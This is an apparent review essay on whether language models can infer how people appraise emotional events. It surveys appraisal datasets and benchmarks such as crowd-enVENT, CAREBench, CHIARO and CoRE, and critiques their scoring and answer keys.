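Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023) collected appraisal ratings for *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*. For their dataset, crowd-enVENT, 2,379 English speakers wrote 6,600 event descriptions by completing sentences such as "I felt anger when…". The prompts covered 12 emotions and a category for events that caused no emotion. When too many people wrote about exams, births and break-ups, the researchers barred common topics. The writers then rated 21 statements about each event, such as "The event was caused by my own behavior", from 1 to 5.

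Next, Troiano and colleagues took 1,200 of the descriptions, hid the emotion words, and gave each text to five new people, who guessed the writer's emotion and 21 ratings. As an incentive, the 5% who came closest earned a £5 bonus.

Across the 21 statements, a reader's guess missed the writer's rating by an average of 1.57 points (root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses). Two readers of the same text differed from each other by slightly less, 1.48 points. The small gap suggests that most of the error would arise between any two people using these scales.

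Troiano and colleagues conclude that readers can successfully reconstruct appraisals, pointing out that for each emotion, the readers' average rating on every statement was within one point of the writers' average. But averages can agree even when individual guesses are too high or too low, and a chatbot has to understand one person. Two people choosing numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by 2.0 on the same measure. If the writers' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, someone who never read the texts and always answered 3 would miss by only 1.41. The real ratings were not spread evenly, so this comparison is rough, but 1.57 does not look like a close match.

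Readers judged some appraisals more accurately than others. The error in the five readers' most common answer was 1.10 for pleasantness, 1.32 for the writer's own responsibility and 1.54 for someone else's. Troiano and colleagues also reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 4 and 5 as yes. By that measure, readers recognised 71% of the events that writers said they had caused themselves and 74% of those caused by somebody else, but only 37% of those that writers attributed to chance or circumstances. It is encouraging that readers usually noticed when someone was to blame, since so much depends on agency, but they seem to have been less ready to accept that nobody was.

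Individual mistakes are more instructive than the scores. One person wrote "That I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". All five readers responded to the death and chose sadness, but the writer had felt pride at having managed the arrangements. Another person wrote about going into hospital, and all five readers correctly guessed fear. Their appraisal ratings were still off by 2.08, perhaps because the readers could not tell from the text whether this was an emergency, planned surgery or a visit to someone else. A reader can therefore name the right emotion without knowing what the event meant to the person.

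Readers who said the event was unfamiliar matched the writers' appraisals slightly better than readers who had experienced something similar. Troiano and colleagues suggest that the first group relied on the text, while the second drew on their own experience. Though small, the difference is a reason to be careful with replies such as "I know exactly how you feel".

The writers' ratings have the same weaknesses as those in other recall studies, and the emotion word in the prompt may have influenced them. They are still better evidence of what an event meant to the writer than a stranger's guess.

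### What a program learned from the ratings

Troiano and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era, on the descriptions that the readers had not seen. Its error in predicting the writers' ratings was 1.40, against 1.46 for the readers' most common answer. The model may have done better partly because it had learned from thousands of writers' own ratings, while the readers had only their general knowledge of people. But it could also give answers such as 2.7, while the readers had to choose a whole number. Cautious answers near the middle do well on this kind of measure, so the result does not establish that the model understood the writers better.

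Knowing the writers' appraisals helped the program only a little in naming the emotion. It scored .59 from the text alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and .61 with the writers' true appraisals added. The gain was much larger for guilt, from .48 to .58, possibly because short descriptions often leave out whether the writer felt responsible. Appraisals hardly seem worth collecting if the only aim is to label the emotion. Their value for an empathetic reply would have to come from what they show about why the person feels that way.

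A description can also involve several people, each with their own appraisals. For a smaller dataset called x-enVENT, annotators rated the appraisals of the writer and everyone else mentioned in the text. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) used it to train a program that makes a separate prediction for each person, and found that this worked better than making one prediction for the whole text. In the promotion example, the trainee is presumably delighted, and a program that gives one answer per message could easily confuse the trainee's appraisals with Anna's.

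### Longer texts, different points of view

The crowd-enVENT descriptions are only about 20 words long, and participants wrote them for a study. Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, wanted text closer to how people ask for support. Their dataset, CovidET-Appraisals, contains 241 posts from a Reddit forum about COVID-19, averaging about 176 words and punctuation marks. Two trained linguistics students rated the posts from 1 to 9 on 24 dimensions taken from Yeo and Ong's review and explained each rating in a sentence or so. Each post took about half an hour.

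The explanations make the ratings easier to check. One poster had read that vaccinated people were still getting long COVID and feared that the pandemic would never end. The annotator gave circumstances the maximum rating for responsibility, other people a 2 and the poster a 1. The annotator explained the 2 by saying that the poster mentions other people who fell ill but does not seem to blame them.

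Both students rated 40 of the posts, and their scores differed by an average of 1.7 points on the nine-point scale. Zhan and colleagues consider this good agreement for such a subjective task. But they did not ask the posters themselves, so two students who agreed could both have misread the poster.

The students could also answer that a post did not mention a dimension, and they did so about 80% of the time for fairness, social norms and personal values. Zhan and colleagues dropped all three from their analysis. People have less reason to complain of unfairness about a virus than about a manager, so the figure might be lower for messages about work. But Anna's message doesn't mention fairness, even though her complaint is about it.

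Yeo and Jaidka (2023), in *The PEACE-Reviews dataset*, argue against relying on readers at all, because a reader's rating measures how someone perceives an emotional experience rather than the experience itself. For their dataset, 700 people each described one good and one bad experience with an expensive product or service, giving 1,400 accounts. The writers rated their own appraisals on 20 dimensions.

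Yeo and Jaidka got fuller accounts by asking people about their appraisals. In a pilot with 18 people, those who wrote an ordinary review wrote 62 words on average and tended to describe the product, while those who answered questions about their appraisals wrote 150 words and explained their reactions. The main study therefore asked people directly whether the purchase was important to them, whether it was what they wanted, and whether it turned out as expected. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that people often leave out their appraisals unless someone asks. Because of these questions, the accounts in PEACE-Reviews are more explicit than most messages to a chatbot. They are also about purchases, which are very different from events such as a bereavement.

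Hannah Rashkin and colleagues released EmpatheticDialogues, the best-known dataset for training empathetic chatbots, in 2019. It has about 25,000 short conversations in which one person describes a situation and another responds. Each conversation has one of 32 emotion labels, such as "angry" or "ashamed", but no record of how the person appraised the situation.

| Dataset | Texts | Appraisal dimensions | Who rated the appraisals |
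|---|---|---|---|
| crowd-enVENT | 6,600 event descriptions | 21 | The writers, plus five readers each for 1,200 texts |
| CovidET-Appraisals | 241 Reddit posts | 24, with written reasons | One or two trained readers |
| PEACE-Reviews | 1,400 accounts of purchases | 20 | The writers |
| EmpatheticDialogues | About 25,000 conversations | None | Nobody |

EmpatheticDialogues has 32 emotion labels, more than the usual handful, and they would distinguish Anna's emotion from Ben's. They would not show that Ben thinks the decision was fair, or that Anna could still appeal. EmpatheticDialogues also contains replies, which the other three datasets lack. But none of the four combines a reply with the appraisals of the person who received it. A program could learn from them to recognise appraisals or to sound sympathetic, but it could not learn how a good reply depends on what the event meant to the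 other person.

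## Can a language model infer how a user has appraised a situation?

The better language models can infer a writer's appraisals from a written story about as well as a human stranger can, but strangers often get them wrong. Models are better at judging whether an event was good or bad for the writer than at judging whom the writer holds responsible, which is the appraisal that best separates anger from guilt and shame.

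### Four tasks and three answer keys

Researchers use quite different tasks to test whether models "understand" emotions. The table illustrates four of these tasks with the example of Ben, who is ashamed that his trainee got the promotion he wanted.

| Task | What the model receives | A correct answer for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion | His message | Shame |
| Rate the appraisals | His message and the statement "I am responsible for this situation" | 5 out of 5 |
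| Explain the appraisals | His message and the question of who was responsible | He blames himself for not having grown in the job |
| Reason backward | The facts, and that he feels ashamed | He probably blames himself |

Naming the emotion is the easiest task for a model to get right without inferring the user's appraisal. Most people who lose a promotion are unhappy about it, so a model could answer "disappointed" without inferring anything about that particular person. Asking the model to reason backward from emotion to appraisal is a useful check, because a model that connects shame with self-blame should be able to infer either from the other. Yongsatianchot, Thejll-Madsen and Marsella (2023), in *What's Next in Affective Modeling?*, tested this by asking GPT-4 to predict a person's goal, belief or emotion from the other two. In 2026 the same three researchers published a systematic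 framework for testing emotion inference with appraisal theory.

Even two tasks about emotions alone can give different results. In *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen gave models stories designed to evoke anxiety, despair, irritation or rage. GPT-4o's ratings of each emotion's strength accounted for 61% of the variation in people's ratings, but when it had to choose a single emotion, its choices did not track people's at all. These figures are rough because there were only four such stories.

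A model's score also depends on the source of the correct answers. Some researchers use the answers of the person who lived through the event, some use those of people who read about it, and others use the predictions of appraisal theory. The person's own account matters most for an empathetic reply. A model that matches readers' answers has learned what most people would assume about Ben, which might well be that he is angry.

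### Tests from 2023 and 2024

An early test, *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023), gave three OpenAI models a questionnaire that psychologists had based on Lazarus's theory of stress and coping. The questionnaire's 18 stories unfold in stages. In half of them the main character faces criticism or a quarrel, and in the other half loses something, such as a close friend who moves away. People who answered the questionnaire felt more in control of the quarrels than of the losses, and less in control as either kind of story went on. GPT-4 also rated control lower as the stories went on, but it rated control about the same for quarrels and losses, so its ratings didn't reflect the difference in coping potential that the stories were written to bring out.

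*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from newer models. In one of its stories, Amy applies to two colleges. The full version includes which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, which college accepts her, and how she feels. Each question leaves out one of these facts and asks for it. Gandhi and colleagues produced 1,280 such questions, some with a picture of a facial expression, from 20 background stories. They put the questions to 567 people and counted how often a model gave the majority's answer.

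| What to infer | One person agrees with the majority | Model agrees with the majority | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 64% | 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 25% |
| Goal congruence | 86% | 89% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 50% |
| Control over the outcome | 73% | 87% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 50% |
| Safety | 70% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 50% |

The models in the table did about as well as a typical person or better, except on safety. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, raised agreement by about seven points on average. But Amy is fictional, so nobody can check what she really thought. The correct answer is whatever most people would assume about her, and the story states most of what they need to know.

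*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) compared GPT-4's appraisal ratings with those of writers and readers, using the 1,200 descriptions in crowd-enVENT rated by both the writer and five readers. On 20 of the 21 appraisals, GPT-4 agreed more with the readers' average than with the writer. For whether someone else was responsible, for example, agreement was .75 with the readers and .59 with the writer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was whether the writer could accept the consequences, on which GPT-4 barely agreed with either the writers or the readers, and the readers hardly agreed with one another.

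Some of this gap arises because the average of five people's ratings varies less than one person's, which makes it easier for almost any rater to match. Still, the result fits Tak and Gratch's interpretation that GPT-4 rates situations as an average observer would. They think this suits many applications, such as storytelling, but say that a model for personal therapy has to follow the individual's own emotional state. An empathetic chatbot is closer to the therapy case.

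EmotionBench, which Huang, Lam and colleagues present in *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, tests a model's own "feelings", not its understanding of a user's. Models fill in a mood questionnaire, imagine themselves in an unpleasant situation, and fill it in again. GPT-4's negative mood score rose by 22 points on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 10 points for people. This measures how GPT-4 plays a character in trouble, and suggests that it exaggerates the character's negative mood. *CoRE*, a newer benchmark described in *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, also examines how models appraise situations they imagine themselves in.

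### Split or steal

In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) tested which appraisals models use when they infer an emotion. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. In their game-show version, John and Bill are playing for $10,000. They promise each other to split the money, then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Two other versions replace the game show with a business deal and a romantic relationship.

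After the outcome, a vignette may add that John thinks it is fair or unfair, and that he holds himself, Bill or both responsible. Either detail can be left out, which gives three versions of fairness and four of responsibility. Combined with four outcomes, three settings and three wordings, these make 432 vignettes.

In the forward task, a model reads a vignette about a person and chooses that person's most likely emotion from six options: anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief. Gemma 7B scored 57.9%, o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%. Random guessing would score about 17%.

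The models also rated how strongly John felt each emotion, and these ratings are more informative. They depended on the outcome and on fairness but hardly on responsibility. When John splits and Bill steals, Yeo and Jaidka expected John to be angriest if the vignette says that he holds Bill responsible, but the models' ratings did not follow that pattern. The models correctly answered whom John held responsible when Yeo and Jaidka asked them directly, but they did not use that appraisal to judge his anger.

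Some models made the opposite mistake and gave fairness too much weight. When a vignette said that John found the outcome unfair, Gemma rated his anger high whatever had happened, even if John himself had stolen the whole prize.

The backward task's 150 prompts give John's emotion but not what happened. The model must infer what both players chose and how John appraised the result. For anger, disappointment and regret, the models usually answered that John had split and Bill had stolen. They rarely answered that both had stolen, although John would also leave with nothing in that case. All four models connected joy with getting what one wants, but they had trouble connecting emotions with responsibility. Llama's ratings of who was responsible did not differ reliably between emotions.

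Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models rely on quick associations, such as linking unfairness with anger, and seldom combine several facts. The anger ratings fit this description. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence, because Yeo and Jaidka took the correct answers from theory and did not ask people. In one set of stories by Gandhi and colleagues, the majority's choice matched the emotion predicted by theory only 41% of the time, while people agreed with one another 69% of the time. Yeo and Jaidka also criticise the models for confusing anger with disappointment, but both emotions are correct under their own answer key when John splits and Bill steals. Some vignettes are also so odd that the right answer is unclear, such as the one in which John has stolen the prize, thinks this unfair and blames Bill.

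Three of the four models were also small even for 2025, so their overall scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. Their trouble with responsibility is still worth following up, because larger models have some of it too.

### Stories whose writers explained themselves

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, tested larger models against the people who had lived through the events. They asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to tell a chatbot about a recent emotional experience. The chatbot asked what had happened, what they had wanted and how it had left them feeling, then put their answers together into a story of about 95 words, which they could correct. The writers next answered an open question on each of five core dimensions:

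- relevance: how much did it matter, and why?
- certainty: did things go as expected?
- congruence: in what ways did it help or hurt?
- control: did they feel in control?
- accountability: who or what was most responsible?

They then rated 22 more specific statements from 1 to 5, such as "This situation is fair and deserved", and chose all the emotions they had felt from ten positive and ten negative groups. For half the stories, five strangers read the text and answered the same questions from the writer's point of view.

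Sun and colleagues gave the tasks to six models. Four were general-purpose, and the other two were PsyLLM, trained on artificial counselling conversations, and EmoLLaMa, trained to analyse emotions in text.

| Who inferred the answers | Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | Positive emotions (higher is better) | Negative emotions (higher is better) | Explanations consistent with the writer's |
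|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | .389 | .615 | .564 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .357 | .490 | .639 | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | .365 | .556 | .630 | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .430 | .513 | .617 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .395 | .450 | .601 | 50% |
| PsyLLM | .349 | .441 | .593 | 48% |
| EmoLLaMa | .443 | .224 | .532 | 50% |

The emotion scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses an emotion or adds a wrong one. Claude and GPT-5.2 did better than the human readers on appraisal ratings and negative emotions, but worse on positive emotions. GPT-5.2 identified hope in only 32% of the stories whose writers reported it, while readers identified it in 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so current systems may do better.

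Claude came closer to the writers' ratings than the readers did, but its error was still large. If Sun and colleagues divided the error by the width of the scale, as is usual, Claude missed by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale and the readers missed by 1.6. As with crowd-enVENT, someone who always chose the midpoint might do about as well. Their normalized error would be about .35 if the writers' ratings were spread evenly, and no model was clearly better than that.

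The models' errors varied by appraisal. On "This is a good situation", Claude's error was .28 and GPT-5.2's was .26. On "Someone else is responsible for this situation", their errors were .39 and .45, and GPT-5.2 did worse than the human readers (.40). Both models judged the writer's own responsibility more accurately (.32 and .34). Accuracy also varied by emotion. Claude recognised anger in 56% of the writers who reported it, but shame or embarrassment in only 31%. The human readers did about the same on shame, so either could easily miss it in a writer like Ben.

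Sun and colleagues also conclude that models explain appraisals less well than people do, but their evidence is weak. It rests partly on how many words an explanation shares with the writer's own, which is a poor measure because two people can say the same thing in different words. EmoLLaMa scored highest on this measure, although it was the worst at rating appraisals. When two evaluators compared explanations with the writers' answers for 100 stories, they judged Claude's and GPT-5.2's explanations consistent with those answers more often than the human readers'. They chose a human reader's explanation as the best slightly more often than Claude's (15.2% to 14.9%), and agreed on the best one only 22% of the time.

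Two of the stories show what a model can get right and wrong. One writer's friend had lost her mother, who was 96 and had long been ill. The writer said the death had not really helped or hurt them. A human reader answered that it hurt because someone they knew had died, while Claude correctly answered that it had not really hurt. Another writer had gone with their wife to a doctor about pain she had had since giving birth six years earlier, and came away with a promising diagnosis. The writer said things had gone pretty much as expected. Claude, answering as the writer, said that their tears had caught them off guard and that leaving with real hope was unexpected. Claude's guess was sensible and moving, but the writer was much calmer than it suggested.

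### Does it help to spell out the appraisals?

If models have some information about appraisals but don't always use it, a developer might try an *appraisal scaffold*, a prompt or reasoning format that makes a model state the user's appraisals before it answers. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by adding either the writer's own explanations or model-generated ones to the story, then having the model rate the appraisals and name the emotions again. The table shows the changes for the four general-purpose models. A negative change means that the error improved or the emotion score got worse.

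| Model | Writer's explanations: appraisal error | Writer's explanations: negative emotions | Model's explanations: appraisal error | Model's explanations: negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −.019 | −.009 | +.017 | −.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | −.022 | −.003 | +.011 | −.103 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −.036 | −.010 | +.020 | −.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.052 | +.005 | −.033 | −.073 |

The writers' explanations made the appraisal ratings more accurate but hardly changed how well a model named the emotions in a given story. The stories may already have made most of those emotions clear, since the chatbot had asked the writers how they felt. One wrote of being "very, very angry and heartbroken" about a cancelled flight. The explanations did improve most models' scores when Sun and colleagues pooled all the stories or gave every emotion equal weight, mainly because the models found more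 of the emotions when given the explanations.

The models' own explanations usually lowered their scores. GPT-5.2's score for negative emotions fell from .63 to about .53, below the human readers' score. Sun and colleagues noticed that models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in their explanations, which may have led them to infer emotions the writer never had.

A study of prompts from November 2026 looks more favourable to appraisal theory. Belay, Ameer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with a prompt that has the model consider goal relevance, goal congruence, agency and coping potential. The models had to name the emotions in short texts in 11 languages. These are the average F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

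| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Appraisal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 123B | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 56.6 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.5 | 62.2 |

Every model scored higher with the appraisal prompt, but the three that already did well gained less than one point. The other two gained much more, though this may be due more to a poor baseline than to appraisal theory. With the step-by-step prompt, Gemma scored only 21 at naming emotions in English but 54 at rating their intensity. A model that can judge how strong an emotion is can presumably tell whether it is present, so there was probably a problem with the step-by-step prompt for naming emotions or with how the answers were scored.

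Results on other tasks give little reason to think that appraisals in particular help. The appraisal prompt lowered the average intensity score for three of the five models. Belay and colleagues also tried a prompt based on Schachter and Singer's two-factor theory, which explains emotion as bodily arousal plus an interpretation of it. For all five models, that prompt beat the appraisal prompt on intensity and on detecting stress in Reddit posts. The appraisal prompt did better at judging the severity of depression for four of the five. Giving a model a more specific list of things to consider may help regardless of which theory the list comes from. Belay and colleagues did not run significance tests, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

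Belay and colleagues' results can also be reconciled with Sun and colleagues', because the two studies took their correct answers from different people. In Belay and colleagues' emotion data, annotators labelled texts that other people had written. A prompt could bring a model's answers closer to the annotators' labels without bringing them closer to what the writers felt.

### The right emotion for the wrong reason

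In one of Belay and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 mini gave the correct emotion labels but doubtful appraisals. The writer complains that Teresa thinks the writer's rapport with their bartenders is imaginary. Annotators had labelled the text with anger, fear and sadness. Using the appraisal prompt, the model named the same three emotions and would be scored as fully correct. It listed the appraisals that Teresa had caused the problem, that the writer could respond or contest it, and that it was not an irreversible loss. These fit anger well, but they give no reason for fear, and the last one counts against sadness.

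GPT-5 mini may not have used the appraisals it listed to reach its answer. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models' explanations reflect how they make their predictions, and that no psychologist assessed the explanations. A correct emotion label is therefore not proof that the list of appraisals given with it is right.

Sun and colleagues tested the connection more directly. They picked cases in which a writer and a reader had rated the same appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint, then replaced the writer's explanation with the reader's. If a model uses the explanation, its ratings should move towards the reader's. Ratings from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen moved this way on most dimensions, while Llama's moved less and EmoLLaMa's hardly moved. Llama had nonetheless named negative emotions better than the human readers, so doing well at naming emotions does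 not show that a model is sensitive to appraisals. The stronger models' results are encouraging because they suggest that these models will change their interpretation when users explain how they see things.

A model can also infer a reasonable appraisal that the user does not hold. If it assumed that Ben finds the decision unfair, many readers would agree, so it would do well on any test that uses readers' answers as the key. Sun and colleagues compared models with the writers, which exposes such mistakes, but the writers' stories contain much more than Ben's message does. A chatbot had asked the writers what they wanted and how they felt, and few users volunteer all that in their first message. None of these tests includes a user who can correct the model, so they don't measure how well it recovers from a wrong guess.

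## Do models recognise that people appraise the same event differently?

Models recognise this only partly. When one event pleases one person and upsets another, the best models name each person's emotion correctly about two thirds of the time when given a hint about who is pleased. Models also give most instances of an emotion much the same appraisal profile, while people's profiles vary more.

Inferring appraisals is only useful if people appraise the same event differently. If losing a promotion made everyone angry for the same reasons, a chatbot could match the event to the label "anger" and would learn nothing more by inferring appraisals. But Anna, Ben and Carla can send the same message while feeling three different emotions, and two angry people can be angry for different reasons. A model therefore has to allow for several emotions after one event, and for several appraisal profiles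 behind one emotion.

### One event, two emotions

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tests whether models can find two opposite emotions in one event. Its benchmark, CHIARO, has 1,000 one-sentence scenes. In one, a shop posts its raffle results. Maya, the winner, takes the voucher, while Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff. The correct answers are joy for Maya and anger for Lena. The sentences contain no emotion words, and Bommana and colleagues also banned giveaways such as "frowns" and "slumped shoulders", so a model has to infer the emotions from the situation.

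The answers come from five positive emotions (joy, pride, relief, gratitude and excitement) and five negative ones (anger, sadness, fear, disgust and embarrassment). Bommana and colleagues score models by macro-F1. For each emotion, this measure combines precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of people with that emotion whom the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

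Macro-F1 is the plain average of the ten F1 scores, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the seven models, with 67.3 out of 100. Four others scored within a point of it, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored lowest, with 59.9.

GPT-5.5's mistakes were lopsided, as a few of the ten emotions show:

| Emotion | People with this emotion in the answer key | Share GPT-5.5 found (recall) | Share correct when GPT-5.5 chose it (precision) |
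|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 221 | 96% | 42% |
| Joy | 201 | 20% | 74% |
| Gratitude | 225 | 36% | 95% |
| Embarrassment | 210 | 95% | 71% |
| Fear | 199 | 88% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 chose relief for about 500 of the 1,000 pleased people, more than twice as many as in the answer key. When it missed joy or gratitude, it usually chose relief instead, and the other models overused relief too. Perhaps models infer that anyone who gets good news had been worried beforehand. That would be an error about appraisals, since relief requires an earlier threat, as in Carla's case.

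But the answer key may be partly to blame. In another scene, Maya sees an email accepting her application and reaches for her phone to call her mother. The key labels her emotion as excitement. CHIARO defines excitement as a response to good things still to come and joy as a response to good things that have already happened, so joy seems at least as good an answer. A real applicant would probably feel some relief too.

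The comparison with people has problems too. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes from posts on a Reddit forum about personal quarrels, and only two annotators labelled them. They agreed on about 86% of the answers (a Cohen's kappa of .83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), then resolved their disagreements together to produce the key. Bommana and colleagues report that the annotators score 93.0 against that key, 26 points above GPT-5.5. But if two people agree on 86% of answers and the key sides with each of them in half of the rest, each will match it about 93% of the time, whatever the task. The annotators' agreement with each other is a fairer standard, and it puts the gap nearer 19 points.

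The prompt also specifies that the two people have contrasting emotions, and it offers only positive options for the pleased person and only negative ones for the other. CHIARO therefore measures how well a model distinguishes between five kinds of pleasure and between five kinds of distress. It cannot show whether the model would have noticed the contrast without being told.

Even with the same help, programs that assign one emotion label to a text did far worse. One scored 79.6 on the kind of text it was trained on, using the same ten emotions, but 29.0 on CHIARO, where guessing would score about 20. Bommana and colleagues think such programs fail because they cannot assign emotions to particular people. But the scoring considered only labels of the correct polarity, which largely removed the need to do so, so the lack of emotion words may matter more.

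### Several people, one event

In a CHIARO scene, different things usually happen to the two people. Maya wins and Lena loses, for example, so the reason they feel differently is in the text. Anna and Ben, by contrast, are in the same position and differ only in how they appraise it. Testing whether a model recognises such differences requires several people's appraisals of the same event, and the model must predict how much those appraisals vary.

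Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*, came closest to such a test. They used three datasets in which several people had rated the same description, including 1,200 crowd-enVENT texts, each rated by five readers. They asked each model for the same rating many times, then compared the average and variance of its answers with those of the human ratings.

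The models predicted readers' average rating better than the variance in their ratings. On crowd-enVENT, a baseline that always gives the most common rating, and so predicts no disagreement, was off by 0.88 on the variance. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the four language models, was off by 0.74, an error only 17% smaller. It cut the baseline's error on the average rating by a third.

Even that 17% may overstate the model's ability. Zhou and colleagues set the randomness of each model's answers to the level that best matched people, and they acknowledge that a model can produce varied answers this way without capturing why people differ. So they also gave two smaller models the personality scores and demographic details of different people. Qwen2.5-7B's error on the variance fell from 0.82 to 0.76, mostly because of the personality scores. Llama 3.1 8B's error on the variance hardly changed, and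 its averages became less accurate.

These models all date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The ratings are also readers' guesses about a writer, so they show how observers disagree about Ben and are only a rough guide to how people in Ben's position would differ.

### One emotion, many appraisals

A model could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an emotion such as guilt always has the same appraisals behind it. The CoRE benchmark, first described in *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, tests for this. The October 2026 version of the paper, *Too Categorical to be Human*, covers 270 everyday scenarios, each written to fit one of the 15 emotions from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study. The researchers asked people and eight models to imagine themselves in a scenario, told them which emotion they felt, and had them rate 17 appraisal dimensions from 1 to 11. They recruited 72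 people in the United States and kept the answers of 41 after quality checks, leaving an average of 3.7 ratings per scenario.

Averaging people's ratings gives each scenario one human appraisal profile, a list of 17 numbers. The researchers treat each profile as a point, so the 18 scenarios about guilt form a cloud of points. They then measure two distances:

- The within-emotion distance shows how varied one emotion is. The researchers split the guilt scenarios into two random halves and measure how far apart the two smaller clouds are. If it is a short distance, one guilty situation gets much the same appraisals as another.
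- The between-emotion distance shows how distinct the emotions are. It is the distance from one emotion's cloud to another's, averaged over all 105 pairs.

Both are Wasserstein distances, which measure roughly how far the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other.

| Measure | People | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Within-emotion distance | 3.60 | 2.15 to 2.80 |
| Between-emotion distance | 4.65 | 5.31 to 5.44 |
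| Between divided by within | 1.29 | 1.90 to 2.53 |
| Macro-F1 for identifying the emotion from a profile (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.63 to 0.80 |

Models separate emotions more sharply than people do, mainly because their profiles vary less within each emotion. The last row shows how well a simple classifier, trained by the researchers, identified the emotion from the appraisal profile alone. It did poorly on people's profiles, though better than the 0.07 expected from guessing, and mistook 47% of the shame scenarios for guilt. It was usually right on the models' profiles. The three newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B, had the most uniform profiles, so progress in general ability has not removed this uniformity.

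People's and models' ratings differed most clearly on agency, or who is responsible for an event. In people's ratings, emotions that differ in agency, such as anger and guilt, were only 1.06 times as far apart as emotions that don't, which could be chance. In the models' ratings, they were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart. CoRE gives the model the emotion, so the model only has to link guilt with the self-blame that usually accompanies it. This may explain why agency had a clear effect here, although Yeo and Jaidka found that models hardly used responsibility to judge John's anger.

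The researchers averaged people's ratings, so these distances show how appraisals vary between situations that evoke guilt, not how two people differ over the same situation. The researchers limit their conclusions accordingly.

### Is the human variety just noise?

Each participant answered 17 questions about each of 30 scenarios, a total of 510 in about an hour. Tired people make random errors, which would also make their profiles look varied. This is the main doubt about CoRE, and the researchers checked it in several ways.

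They first tested whether each person differed from the other raters in a consistent way. These differences correlated at .66 across two random halves of a person's scenarios, so the disagreement is far from random, though it could include consistent mistakes. One question puts "tried to consider the cause" at the low end of the scale and "tried to shut it out" at the high end, while a similar question about attention uses the reverse order. Anyone who misread one of these scales would probably misread it in every scenario.

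Averaging ratings from more people should remove noise, and it did bring the human ratings a little closer to the models'. The human ratio of between-emotion to within-emotion distance rose from 1.09 with one rater per scenario to 1.29 with all of them. The researchers project that it would reach 1.39 with unlimited raters, still well below the lowest model's 1.90.

They also added noise to the models' ratings to match the uncertainty in people's. The classifier's scores for models fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, still at least twice the score for people, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It may explain much of it, though. With the added noise, the average within-emotion distance for models rose from 2.4 to 3.2, compared with 3.6 for people, closing more than half of the gap.

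The study also found that models agree with one another more than groups of people do, but noise affects this finding even more. For the same emotion, the clouds of two models were 2.37 apart on average, compared with 4.14 for two groups of about five people. With matched noise, the models were 3.76 apart, which is still closer than the groups of people on all 15 emotions but shrinks the gap by nearly four fifths. The groups had also rated fewer scenarios than the models, which inflates the distances between groups, and the researchers corrected for this separately from the noise. Models probably do agree with one another more than people do, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

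### Labels, personas and training

Naming the emotion in the prompt might push a model towards the textbook profile. When the researchers removed the label, the models' profiles became more varied, but the distance ratio stayed higher than people's for every model (1.47 to 2.01, against about 1.31). A language model used as a judge also found that 47% of the models' descriptions of the feeling did not match the intended emotion. Counting only the scenarios that a model had read as intended did not close the gap with people.

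Asking the models how someone else would appraise the scenario made the profiles even more uniform. The models whose effort scores changed rated unpleasant situations as demanding less effort from another person than from the character they were playing. This version of the task is more relevant to empathy because a chatbot reading a user's message is always judging someone else's situation.

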